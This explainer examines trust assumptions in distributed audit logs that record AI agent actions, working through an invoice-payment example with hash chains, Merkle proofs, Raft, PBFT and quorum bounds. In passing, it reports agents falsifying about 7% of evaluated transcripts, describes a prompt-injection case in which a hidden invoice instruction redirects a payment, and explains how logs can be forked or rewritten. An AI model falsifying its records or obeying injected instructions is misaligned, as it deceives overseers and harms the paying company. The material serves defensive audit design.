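# Trust assumptions of distributed audit logs that record the actions of AI agents

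## What does a distributed audit log of agent actions contain, and whom must it be trusted against?

An AI agent consists of a language model, which takes actions through software tools, and the program that runs the model. Companies let agents send email, change code and pay bills. An audit log records what an agent did, normally with one entry per action, in order. In a distributed audit log, several parties keep or check the record so that no single party can secretly alter it.

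People turn to the log when something has gone wrong and the organisations involved disagree about it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) starts from cases such as a coding agent that deleted a production database, after which investigators have to establish which command ran and whether a person approved it. The law is also beginning to require such records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act obliges high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given dispute or who should write them.

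Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the cryptography in their system as standard, and it is standard in most other designs in this field too. The designs differ in who has to be honest for the log to be of any use.

### One payment, from model output to log entry

In this example, a company's agent pays supplier invoices and makes 1,000 tool calls (requests from the model to outside software) a day. Call 412 on one day is a payment of 48,000 euros, which somebody later wants to hide. Seven logging nodes, N1 to N7, hold the log. A logging node is a machine, run by a named party, that stores, orders or cosigns entries. The seven nodes belong to several organisations, none of which runs them all.

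To make the payment, the model outputs a short structured passage that names a tool, such as `pay_invoice`, and gives a payee, an account number, an amount and an invoice number. The harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, reads this passage, applies any rules the company has set (for instance, that a person must approve anything above 10,000 euros) and sends the request to the payment tool. The tool contacts the bank, which returns a reference number, and the harness passes that number to the model as the result of the call.

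A component on this path, the recorder, observes the action and writes the entry. It is usually part of the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all sixteen. The recorder signs the entry and sends it to the logging nodes. From time to time, the nodes issue a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's length and of a hash that commits to all its entries.

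| Party | Who it is in the example | What it does with call 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model and its harness | Proposes the payment and sends it to the tool |
| Operator | The company | Runs the agent, sets its rules, usually holds the recorder's signing key |
| Recorder | A component in the harness, or one on the way to the bank | Observes the payment, writes and signs the entry |
| Replica | A logging node with a full copy of the log | Votes on the new entry and stores it |
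| Witness | An outside party, such as an accounting firm | Cosigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness saw |
| Auditor | Whoever later asks about the payment | Obtains the entry and checks it against a checkpoint |

A design does not have to fill every role. All seven nodes may be replicas, or one may keep the log while the other six act as witnesses. These two arrangements require different people to be honest.

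The entry itself might look like this:

```
number        412
time          09:53:17
agent         invoice-agent, version 3.2
for           accounts clerk no. 7
tool          pay_invoice
arguments     payee, account, 48,000.00 EUR, invoice no.
approval      grant 2209, from the authorization server
result        accepted, with the bank's reference
previous      hash of entry 411
signature     made with the recorder's key
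```

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a fuller scheme with eight fields. Four record the stages of an action: what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, whether a person approved, and what actually ran. A fifth records the effects. The other three record the documents the agent had read, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. Because the proposal and the execution have separate fields, an investigator can see whether the harness sent a bank a different amount from the one the model proposed. The scheme leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

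The fields in each entry limit what the log can show. Zhao found that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards, includes the requested action among its seven minimum audit fields but omits the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could be flawless and still show only that the agent paid someone at 09:53.

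Everyone who uses the log has to agree on an entry's exact bytes before it can be protected. One program might write an amount as "48000" and another as "48,000.00", and an auditor comparing the two hashes would wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the entry. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore adds a step between capturing an event and hashing it, in which the recorder converts the event to a single fixed format with rules for field order, character encoding and timestamps.

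### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, even the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. The recorder creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signature doesn't show that the record is true, since a recorder that writes "4,800 euros" for a payment of 48,000 still produces a valid signature.

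In a hash chain every entry contains the hash of the one before it:

$$e_i.\mathrm{prev} = H(e_{i-1})$$

If someone changes entry 412, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 413. To hide the change, a forger must update the hash stored in entry 413, which changes that entry's own hash, and so on through the remaining 588 entries of the day. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds to record and chain one entry, and at that rate the whole repair takes under 30 milliseconds. A forger who holds both the full chain and the signing key can therefore rewrite the log without detection, unless someone else has kept a later hash.

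In their tamper tests, they edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. It caught the other nine only because the later hashes were left unchanged, which a forger might not do.

A chain is also slow to check, since an auditor checking one payment has to go through every entry between it and a hash the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the reference definition of a Merkle tree for logs. It specifies a protocol for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

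A tree of four entries can be computed by hand if a toy function replaces SHA-256. In this example, calls 411 to 414 are payments of 1,200, 48,000, 3,500 and 26,000 euros. The function hashes each entry by multiplying the amount in hundreds of euros by 7, adding 3, and keeping the remainder after division by 97. It joins two values by adding 10 times the left one, 3 times the right one and 1, and again keeping the remainder after division by 97.

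```
                  k = 76
               /          \
          g = 96          h = 93
          /    \          /    \
      a = 87  b = 65  c = 54  d = 77
        411     412     413     414
```

For call 412, the sum is 7 × 480 + 3 = 3,363, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 97, so b is 65. Joining a and b gives 870 + 195 + 1 = 1,066, which leaves 96, so g is 96. Joining g and h gives 960 + 279 + 1 = 1,240, which leaves 76, the root. The log's keeper signs the root together with the log's length, four, to make the checkpoint. If somebody later changes the 48,000 to 4,800, b becomes 48, g becomes 45 and the root changes from 76 to 51.

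(The toy uses different formulas for entries and for joins, and so do real trees. Laurie and colleagues put a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner value of the tree as an entry.)

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. An auditor who has entry 412 and the signed checkpoint, 76, needs only two more numbers, a = 87 and h = 93. The auditor computes 65 from the entry, joins it with 87 to get 96, joins that with 93 to get 76, and compares the result with the checkpoint. The auditor does not see the other three payments. In the full day's log of 1,000 entries, the proof for entry 412 is ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

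A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose three more payments arrive, of 2,000, 700 and 9,500 euros. Their part of the tree hashes to 27, and joining 76 with 27 gives a new root of 66. An auditor who kept the old root, 76, asks for a proof and receives the single number 27. The auditor computes 760 + 81 + 1 = 842 and finds that the remainder, 66, matches the new checkpoint. If the keeper had meanwhile reduced call 412 to 4,800 euros, the new root would be 10 and would not match the auditor's result. With the toy function, the keeper could solve for a false number to send in place of 27, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. If the old log's length is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more values, but never more than eleven for 1,000 entries.

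Both proofs start from a checkpoint that the auditor already has. The auditor cannot tell by hashing alone whether other people have the same checkpoint.

### Five properties that fail separately

A seller who calls a log "tamper-proof" might mean any of several things. It helps to distinguish five properties, because any one of them can fail while every check on the other four succeeds.

Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the recorded entries. If the log is a plain file without hashes and a clerk changes an amount from 48,000 to 4,800, the amount is wrong, but there are still 1,000 entries, every reader gets the same file, the server is up, and no outsider has read anything.

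Completeness means that every action within a stated scope has an entry. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, and the harness never passes one of them, a payment, to the recorder. The log then has 999 genuine entries, and every proof still verifies. The numbering has no gap because the recorder numbers only what it receives. Zhao gives a constructed teaching example in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed and hash-chained log holds only three and still verifies. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder.

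The keeper of a log can also show different versions to different readers. It might show the bank a version in which call 412 is 48,000 euros and the tax office one in which it is 4,800, each with its own signed checkpoints and valid proofs. Such conflicting versions are called a fork, a split view or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can evade their auditing mechanisms in this way, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, chains and trees alone detected none of ten forks, while comparison with roots published outside the log detected all ten.

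Availability means that readers can get the entries when they need them. If the entries are lost, a surviving root hash still proves that a log existed, but nobody can reconstruct the payment from it. Losing the entries may therefore serve someone who wants to hide call 412 almost as well as forging them. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a storage migration destroys an hour of approval records, and the auditor can no longer determine whether anyone had authorised a particular email.

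Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read the log's contents. An employee at the firm that runs N5 would breach it by copying the company's supplier names and prices, even though the log would remain correct, complete, uniform and online. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit this exposure by storing encrypted details separately and putting only their hashes in the log, though the tool name, the time and the recorder's identity remain unencrypted. Confidentiality also conflicts with availability, because each additional node with a full copy makes the log harder to lose but gives another organisation's staff a chance to read it.

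### What a trust assumption has to state

A trust assumption specifies who must behave correctly, how many of them, and for how long. For example, a log might depend on at least one of the nodes N1 to N7 keeping entry 412 unaltered, and handing it over on request, for as long as the tax authority can reopen the accounts. This assumption is usable because an outsider can look up who runs the nodes and judge whether to believe it.

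Published assumptions are often shorter than this. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways of committing to a log and give the assumption behind each in a word or two: the operator, the signing key, the log operator, the operator of a timestamping service, or the liveness of a blockchain. These labels identify what must be trusted, but not for how long. The duration matters a great deal for a signing key, because a thief who steals the key in year five can sign a new history for year one, and only someone who kept an old checkpoint could show that it is false.

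The same paper's threat model is more exact, and requires at least one of three things to hold: the published roots stay available and unchangeable, the verifiers' keys and any outside monitoring stay uncompromised, or a copy of the raw log exists elsewhere from before the attack. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for assigning responsibility after accidents among cooperating machines, rests on three assumptions that must all hold: every component can run again exactly as before, all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. The third assumption rules out only theft, so the rightful holders of the keys may still act maliciously in any way. For an invoice agent, the second assumption looks like the hardest to meet. A manager who edits a supplier's account number in a shared database redirects the payment without sending any message,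 and Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who has only the record cannot see influence through a shared environment.

An assumption that a system is independent means little unless the adversary is named. In Zhao's model, the party under audit is the agent and the team that runs it. A mail gateway or an authorization server (the system that issues permissions) therefore counts as independent if other teams run it, even inside the same firm. That is reasonable if the worry is a rogue team, but not if the worry is the company, because the same management can give orders to both teams. According to Brömme, an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain may reveal tampering, but one still has to trust the operator. The two positions are compatible because they concern different adversaries.

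### Faulty nodes and the people behind them

An honest node follows the protocol. A crashed node stops, temporarily or permanently, and sends nothing, but it never sends anything false. A dishonest, or Byzantine, node may lie, stay silent or collude with other dishonest nodes, for example by sharing keys or agreeing on a false version of the log.

An auditor cannot tell some of these apart from outside. If N3 does not respond to a request for entry 412, its power supply may have failed or its administrator may be withholding the entry. Collusion can mislead an auditor who compares answers from different nodes. If N5 and N6 both give the figure of 4,800 euros, the second answer confirms the first only if the two nodes are not working together. An honest node can also turn dishonest after a takeover, a bribe or a break-in. How many bad nodes a log can tolerate depends on whether they only stop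 working or also give false answers.

Adversaries with different powers can cause these faults, and the agent is the one closest to the recorded actions. An attacker might hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice that makes the agent send 48,000 euros to the attacker's account. A hijacked agent can make any tool call its permissions allow. In a well-built system it has no signing key and cannot write to the log, but it may still be able to alter the record if the recorder runs in the same environment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

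The operator is far more powerful because it runs the harness, and it normally also runs the recorder and holds the recorder's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues model an adversary who takes over the agent's host at a time $t_c$ and may then edit, delete, reorder or fork the log. Their system protects entries from before $t_c$ but does not guarantee that later ones are true, a limit they take from Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 work on audit logs. For an outside intruder, $t_c$ is the moment of the break-in. An operator has control from the start, so the protection depends on when it decides to lie. Outside checkpoints from the day of call 412 would make it hard for the company to alter an honest entry undetected a month later, but they would not help if the company meant to hide the payment from the beginning and never wrote a true entry.

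Even if the operator records an entry honestly, it can still alter that entry until the next checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 entries, entry 412 has no outside protection until entry 500 arrives. At 1,000 calls spread evenly over a day, that takes a little over two hours.

An insider at a logging node, such as the administrator of N5, has a valid key for that node, a copy of whatever it stores, and control over what it sends and to whom. Signature checks do not stop such a person. Du and Chen let an insider's malicious message pass verification under the insider's name, and they regard this as the right outcome because it establishes who was responsible. Their system also makes deletions easy to notice, because every message cites the hashes of the messages it responds to. If an insider removes call 412, the bank's confirmation still cites its hash, and the system lists the payment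 as missing.

The administrator of N5 cannot forge a convincing version of entry 412 alone, because the entry needs the recorder's signature and the company holds the recorder's key. The company alone cannot access the copy on N5. Together, they can replace the entry with one for 4,800 euros that has all the required signatures. The change can then be detected only by comparing the entry with copies and checkpoints at other organisations.

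## How many replicas must be honest?

If the company and the administrator of N5 replace entry 412 together, N5's version will differ from the one on the other six nodes, and an auditor who asks only N5 will get the false one. Replication protocols guard against this by recognizing an entry only after a quorum, a fixed minimum number of nodes, has accepted it. If N1 to N7 are all replicas, the number that must be honest depends on what the others might do and on how long messages can take to arrive.

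### Nodes that crash but never lie

Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout published in 2014, is a widely used protocol that tolerates crashed nodes but not dishonest ones. In a group of seven nodes, one acts as leader. It numbers each new entry, sends it to the other six, and treats it as final once four nodes, including itself, have stored it. If the leader stops, the others elect a new one with at least four votes, and no node votes for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Any two groups of four share at least one member, so at least one voter holds every final entry, and the winner must hold them too.

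Any two quorums of q nodes share at least 2q − n nodes, because together they have 2q members and only n different nodes exist. Two quorums of four out of seven nodes therefore share at least one. Majority quorums keep a log consistent and running through f crashes if n is at least 2f + 1, so seven nodes can tolerate three crashes.

The shared node has to be honest, though. Suppose the company, which holds the recorder's key, signs two versions of entry 412, one for 48,000 euros and one for 4,800. N4 is the leader and colludes with the company. It sends the 48,000 version to N1, N2 and N3 and the 4,800 version to N5, N6 and N7. Each version now has the support of four nodes, because N4 counts in both groups. N4 then reports to each group that its version is final, so one dishonest node out of seven has forked the log.

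*A Blockchain-based Traceability System for AI-Driven Engine Blade Inspection* (2026) describes BladeChain, a log whose designers knowingly accepted this risk. A manufacturer, an airline, a maintenance company and a regulator share the log, and three nodes running Raft put its records in order. The designers chose Raft because they assumed that known ordering nodes would not be dishonest, and because it is faster and simpler to run than the alternatives. With three nodes, Raft can tolerate one crash but no dishonest node. The organisations' own machines execute and sign each record before the ordering nodes see it, which limits the damage a dishonest ordering node could do. It could not invent an inspection, but it could withhold one or send the airline and the regulator different sequences of records. The assumption of honesty may be reasonable among firms with contracts and reputations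 at stake, but it looks weaker for a log that people consult mainly when those firms are already in dispute.

### Why dishonest nodes require 3f + 1

Let f be the largest number of dishonest nodes the log should withstand. The dishonest nodes may all stay silent, and the log has to carry on without them, so a quorum cannot be larger than the number of remaining nodes:

$$q \le n - f$$

To prevent a fork, any two quorums must share at least one honest node, which will refuse to sign a second version. The overlap therefore has to exceed f:

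$$2q - n \ge f + 1$$

Putting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into the second condition gives

$$2(n - f) - n \ge f + 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f + 1$$

When n is 3f + 1, the first condition requires q to be at most 2f + 1 and the second requires it to be at least 2f + 1, so the quorum size must be 2f + 1.

The log must allow for f twice, once for silence and once for lies, even though the same f nodes cannot do both, because a replica cannot tell a silent node from a slow one. After n − f nodes have answered, the missing f may be honest nodes on a bad connection, and the f liars may all be among those that answered. The n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the lies.

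The derivation covers protocols that use quorums. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites an older proof that no protocol can guarantee agreement with a third of the nodes dishonest if the network is "partially synchronous". In such a network, messages may take arbitrarily long for a while, but eventually they arrive on time. Hardware that stops a node from signing two versions relaxes the bound. According to *Right to History* (2026), one such device raises the tolerable share of dishonest nodes from a third to a half.

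With four nodes, f is 1 and the quorum is three. Suppose N4 is dishonest, and N1, N2 and N4 sign the 48,000 version. The 4,800 version also needs three signatures, but it can get only two, from N3 and N4, because N1 and N2 are honest and an honest node signs only one entry for each number. If N4 stays silent instead, N1, N2 and N3 still form a quorum. If N3 is dishonest too, N1, N3 and N4 can sign one version while N2, N3 and N4 sign the other, which forks the log. If N3 and N4 both stay silent, only two nodes remain and the log halts.

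With seven nodes, f is 2 and the quorum is five, so any two quorums share at least three nodes. If N6 and N7 are dishonest, they can sign both versions of entry 412, but each version still needs three honest signatures. The five honest nodes sign only once each and cannot supply all six, so both versions cannot reach a quorum. N6 and N7 cannot halt the log either, since N1 to N5 form a quorum without them.

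If N5 joins them, the three dishonest nodes need only two honest signatures for each version. They can show the 48,000 version to N1 and N2 and the 4,800 version to N3 and N4, so that both versions get five signatures. They can also block new entries by staying silent, because the remaining four nodes are one short of a quorum. They still cannot get an entry accepted without honest nodes, because that takes five signatures.

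The seven organisations could choose a different quorum, and the choice trades one kind of failure against the other:

| Quorum out of seven | Dishonest nodes needed to fork the log | Silent nodes needed to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Requiring a quorum of six of the seven nodes would make the audit log very hard to fork, but two power failures would stop it. Adding nodes does not always let a log tolerate more dishonest ones. Five or six nodes tolerate one dishonest node, just as four do, and tolerating three takes ten nodes. These figures assume that the nodes are run independently, so if one company runs three of the seven, a single bad decision by that company can fork the log.

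The auditor also has to use the quorum. An auditor who downloads entry 412 from one replica and checks nothing else is trusting that replica alone. If at most two replicas are dishonest, it is enough to check that a checkpoint has five valid signatures or that three replicas give identical answers, since at least one of the three must be honest.

### One round for call 412

Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, or PBFT, which Castro and Liskov published in 1999, was the first practical protocol of this kind for a partially synchronous network. In the original, replicas send their votes to one another. Sheng and colleagues describe a version in which the votes go through the leader and every message carries a signature. With N1 as leader, call 412 passes through it as follows:

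1. The recorder sends its signed entry to N1, which proposes it to all replicas as number 412.
2. Each replica checks the proposal and that it has not already voted for another entry with this number under this leader. It then signs a "prepare" vote. N1 collects five such votes into a certificate and sends the certificate to everyone.
3. A replica that receives the certificate locks on the entry, which means that it will not vote for a different entry 412 unless a later leader can justify one. It signs a "commit" vote, and N1 collects five of these into another certificate.
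4. Replicas that receive the commit certificate add the entry to their logs and send the recorder a reply with the certificate attached.

The "prepare" votes already prevent two versions of an entry under one leader, by the counting argument above. The "commit" votes protect the entry when the leader changes. Suppose replicas treated an entry as final after the "prepare" certificate, and N1 failed after sending that certificate to N2 alone. N2 would then record 48,000 euros as final in entry 412. The next leader might hear from five other replicas, none of which had seen the certificate, and propose a different entry 412.

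With the additional vote, an entry becomes final only after five replicas, at least three of them honest, have signed that they are locked on it. A new leader that wants to propose a different entry must show signed reports from five replicas that they hold no such lock. Any five of the seven replicas include at least one of the three honest ones, which reports its lock, so the new leader can propose only the 48,000 version.

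A dishonest leader can still waste time by sending different proposals to different replicas, so that none gets five votes, or by sending nothing. The replicas then time out and move to the next leader, so with two dishonest nodes the log may lose two turns in a row. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, makes this delay a central objection to leader-based protocols. The objection is strongest for the systems Jo has in mind, where agents vote on each other's answers and every failed round requires another set of calls to language models. A replica in an audit log only checks signatures and hashes, so a failed round wastes little beyond the timeout.

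The five signatures from a completed round also don't prove that the payment took place. The replicas have checked the entry's form, its signature and its place in the log, but none of them saw the payment. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) makes the same distinction in proposing a shared log for handling software flaws that AI systems find. A final entry in that log records that the workflow accepted an event, but doesn't establish whether the flaw is real.

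### If every message arrives on time

Fewer replicas must be honest if the network delivers every message within a known time. Replicas can then treat any replica that misses the deadline as faulty, and with signed messages, n = 2f + 1 replicas are enough to tolerate f dishonest ones. Seven replicas would tolerate three dishonest ones instead of two.

The quorum is now only four, and two quorums may share just one node, which may be dishonest. Waiting makes up for the smaller overlap. In a typical protocol, a replica forwards the leader's signed proposal to all the others and waits for twice the maximum delay before it accepts the entry. By then, every other honest replica has either received this version before voting, or already voted for a conflicting one and sent that version to the waiting replica. If the replica receives a conflicting version, it does not accept the entry.

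If the maximum delay is one second, each entry takes at least two seconds. A more serious problem is that the log can fork if messages take longer than the assumed maximum. Suppose someone floods the connections between N1, N2 and N3 on one side and N5, N6 and N7 on the other, so that messages between the groups take a minute. A dishonest leader, N4, can then send each group a different version of entry 412, and both groups will accept what they receive after two seconds. This is the same fork as in the Raft example, and it again takes only one dishonest node. PBFT would not fork under this attack, because it needs five nodes to agree and each group has only four, including N4.

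Assuming a fixed maximum delay may be realistic for nodes in one data centre, but for seven organisations connected by the public internet, it means trusting everyone who could slow the traffic not to delay it beyond that limit. Jo assumes a known maximum delay for a system in which agents generate and score answers, and recommends a cautious timeout because language models differ in how long they take to answer.

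### When the log stops

Sheng and colleagues define two guarantees of replication. Safety means that no two honest replicas output different sequences of entries, and liveness means that a submitted entry eventually appears in the log. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one node may crash. PBFT stays safe however slow the network is, but guarantees liveness only when messages arrive on time.

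The quorum arithmetic shows only safety, not liveness. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* proposes 3f + 1 validators with quorums of 2f + 1, so any two quorums share at least f + 1 validators, but it states that these numbers do not demonstrate liveness.

When the log halts, the company must decide whether its agent keeps working. If three of the seven nodes go offline for two hours, the invoice agent will have about 83 calls to make in that time. The company can make it wait for the commit certificate before every call. This keeps the log complete, but suppliers are paid late, and anyone who can take down three nodes can stop the company's payments. Or the company can let the agent carry on and submit the entries afterwards. Until the log resumes, those entries exist only on the operator's machines, where the operator can change or drop them, so a company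 that wanted to hide call 412 would have a reason to cause the halt.

A mixed rule seems more sensible than either extreme. For instance, the agent could wait for the log to resume before making any payment above 10,000 euros, and make smaller ones while the recorder sends their entries to whichever replicas are still running. Four replicas cannot make an entry final, but they can sign that they received it. If at most two nodes are dishonest, at least one of any three signatures comes from an honest replica, so the operator could not later deny the entry. The order of the entries would not be settled until the log resumed.

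### Finding the culprits after a fork

Once three of the seven replicas are dishonest, PBFT no longer guarantees agreement, but their signatures may still identify them. Sheng and colleagues asked how many culprits an investigator can prove guilty after a fork, how many honest replicas must supply their stored messages, and how many replicas can be dishonest before this method fails.

If PBFT uses signed messages and the log forks because three or four of the seven nodes are dishonest, an investigator can prove that at least three nodes are guilty using stored messages from one honest node. In the simplest case, both versions of entry 412 became final under the same leader. Each version has a commit certificate with five signatures, so at least three nodes signed both. An honest node never votes for two versions of the same entry under the same leader, so the two certificates prove that those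 nodes were dishonest.

If the versions became final under different leaders, the investigator also needs the later leader's proposal. Suppose five replicas signed the commit certificate for 48,000 euros under N1, and a later leader finalized 4,800 euros with a proposal that included signed reports from five replicas claiming not to hold a lock on the 48,000 version. At least three replicas must have signed both the certificate and a report, which shows that they committed to the 48,000 version and then concealed it. An honest replica that kept the proposal has this evidence, so replicas should store the protocol's messages as well as the entries.

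Sheng and colleagues also prove that if five or more of seven nodes are dishonest, no procedure can guarantee identifying even one of them.

Small design choices can remove the evidence needed to identify dishonest replicas. A faster variant of PBFT replaces most signatures with message authentication codes, which two nodes compute from a key they share. A code convinces the receiver that a message came from the other node, but it can't prove this to an outsider because the receiver could have computed the code too. Sheng and colleagues show that in this variant, an investigator may be unable to prove that any particular replica misbehaved, even with the messages of every honest replica.

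Their argument, restated here for the seven nodes, compares two situations that leave identical stored messages. In both, the investigator finds votes from N1, N2, N5, N6 and N7 for 4,800 euros and votes from N3, N4, N5, N6 and N7 for 48,000. In the first situation, N1, N2 and N7 are dishonest and forged the votes of N5 and N6 for the smaller amount. In the second, N3, N5 and N6 are dishonest, N5 and N6 voted for both amounts, and N7's vote for the larger amount is forged. The investigator cannot tell which situation occurred, so anyone they accuse might be innocent.

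In HotStuff, a later protocol that needs fewer messages when the leader changes, one field of the "prepare" vote affects how many culprits an investigator can identify and how many honest replicas that requires. Sheng and colleagues examined three equally safe variants that differ in this field. If the field holds the number of the earlier round on which the vote relies, one honest replica's messages are enough to convict three of seven nodes. If it holds only a hash of the earlier certificate, the investigator needs messages from three honest replicas. If the field is missing, the investigator can prove the guilt of at most one culprit. Signatures that combine into a single value without revealing who signed also make culprits hard to identify, so Sheng and colleagues replace them with ones that list the signers.

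With any secure protocol that uses 2f + 1 replicas and relies on a maximum message delay, an investigator can prove at most one culprit after a fork, even with all the honest replicas' records. A consortium that chooses this model to tolerate three dishonest nodes instead of two gives up most of its ability to assign blame if more than three are dishonest.

Researchers have disagreed about whether PBFT supports this kind of accountability. The Polygraph paper, which presents a protocol built for it, argued that PBFT does not support it and could not without major changes. Sheng and colleagues reply that Polygraph's definition of accountability is too narrow, because it requires the two replicas that disagree to find the culprits by themselves. The wider definition fits an audit log better, since an outside investigator can ask all seven organisations for their records.

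IA-CCF, a ledger for consortia that Shamis and colleagues presented in 2022, is designed to assign blame however many replicas misbehave. Replicas write their signed protocol messages into the ledger itself, and clients get receipts for their transactions. Anyone can later compare the ledger with the receipts and find replicas that signed contradictory statements. This works only if a client kept the receipt and someone has the power to make the members hand over the ledger. In the payment example, the client would naturally be the recorder, which belongs to the company. The bank or the supplier should hold a copy of the receipt in case the company is the suspect.

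### Members who join, leave or lose their keys

The arithmetic assumes that everyone agrees on who the seven nodes are. Suppose N8 replaces N7, and some replicas learn of the change before others. The two lists contain eight nodes in total, so a group of five from the old list and a group of five from the new one may share only two nodes, and both may be dishonest. With Raft's majority quorums, the two groups may share none.

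To avoid this, the old and new lists must never both be valid for the same entry number. The members can record the change in the log, for example as entry 600, signed by five old members. From entry 601 on, only the new list is valid. Raft instead has a transitional phase in which an entry needs a majority of each list. In either case, an auditor checks a recent entry by starting from the original list and following each signed change.

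Departures can weaken a log even if no other node becomes dishonest. If N6 and N7 are dishonest and N1 leaves without a replacement, the remaining six nodes tolerate only one dishonest node. N6 and N7 could then fork the log if the quorum is four, or halt it if the quorum is five. If the operator alone can edit the membership list, it can also replace honest members one at a time until it controls a quorum.

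Former members' signing keys are a danger for much longer. Suppose that after six years all seven founding organisations have left and their successors are honest. Somebody then acquires five of the founders' keys from old backups or from the assets of a bankrupt firm. If the company supplies the recorder's signature, that person can sign a version of entry 412 that gives the amount as 4,800 euros, followed by a false entry that hands the log over to other nodes. An auditor who has only the founding list sees two histories with equally valid signatures. This can happen even if no more than two of the running nodes were ever dishonest at the same time. We must therefore also assume that no one ever obtains five of the founding keys.

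Founders can promise to destroy their keys when they leave, but outsiders cannot verify that no copy survives. Some signature schemes replace the private key at regular intervals, so a thief cannot use today's key to sign for an earlier period. These work only if the node erased the earlier keys. IA-CCF records membership and key changes in a separate part of its ledger, so an auditor can establish which keys were valid when an entry was written. A thief with enough old keys could still write a different list of changes. As with a single stolen key, the more robust defence is an old checkpoint or a current list of members from a source the thief does not control.

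### What proposals for agents assume

Designers of agent systems often use a blockchain or a similar replicated ledger without saying how many of its nodes may be dishonest. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for agents from different organisations that records the hashes of a task's data and the task's status changes on a blockchain, and stores the full data elsewhere. The paper claims that a status change achieves Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus once it is on the chain, but its protocols leave the choice of chain open and don't specify the number of nodes (n) or how many of them may be faulty (f).

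The thresholds that Zou and colleagues give apply to the agents taking part in a task. In one example, three of five authorised agents must sign before production counts as confirmed. Such a threshold sets how many agents must agree that a step is complete, but it does not limit how many ledger nodes can lie about what they stored. The design also sends the contract a list of the signers with the combined signature, so an investigator can tell which agents approved a step.

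The speed measurements by Zou and colleagues also leave out the time separate organisations need to reach agreement. They ran a test blockchain on a single server and excluded network delay. Recording a change of status took 64 milliseconds on average. In the version of PBFT described above, five messages must travel one after another between the leader's proposal and the final entry. If each takes 40 milliseconds, that adds 200 milliseconds. The total would still be under a second, as they claim for their system, but they did not test this on a ledger with independent nodes.

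The same team's successor, *InterSAGE* (2026), no longer requires a blockchain, partly so that it can run on isolated networks. An organisation that adopts it without a ledger has no set of replicas to which an honesty threshold would apply, and needs another way to ensure that all parties see the same history. One possibility is to have witnesses cosign checkpoints, but witnesses have their own honesty thresholds.

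*A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception-Reasoning-Action Pipelines* (2025) uses Hyperledger Fabric, a ledger system with known members, to check and record the actions of agents in simulated traffic control, healthcare and inventory management. The network has three peers, which run the checks and store the results, and one ordering service. Under the 3f + 1 rule, tolerating one dishonest node takes four nodes, so three are too few. Fabric's ordering service sets the sequence of entries, so an organisation that runs it alone can delay or withhold entries however many peers there are. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider the records kept by Fabric-based control of agents too coarse for auditing individual actions.

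A quorum can also agree on records that do not match what happened in the systems they describe. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) includes a check for this. For each successful action in the log, its verifier looks for a database change with the same identifier. It flags any change that no logged request produced as an injected write. It then tests whether the stored data match the request exactly. In the invoice system, this check would expose an administrator who edited a supplier's account number directly in the database, provided the database's own log was accurate.

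Several other systems state a bound on dishonest participants, but it covers the agents that choose an answer. In Jo's system, DecentLLMs, one group of agents writes answers and another scores them, and the number of dishonest agents in a group of N must be below (N − 1)/2, rounded down. With seven scoring agents, that permits two, although the formula that combines the scores could withstand three. According to Jo, the earlier system BlockAgents needs a majority of votes, while Trusted MultiLLMN, also earlier, needs two thirds of the votes weighted by reputation, so one well-regarded agent may count for more than several others. The scoring agents in DecentLLMs then write the question, answers and scores to a blockchain. Five honest scorers out of seven can protect the choice of answer, but whether the record survives unchanged depends on the blockchain's nodes, which the bound does not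 cover.

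## Can outside witnesses keep a single log operator honest?

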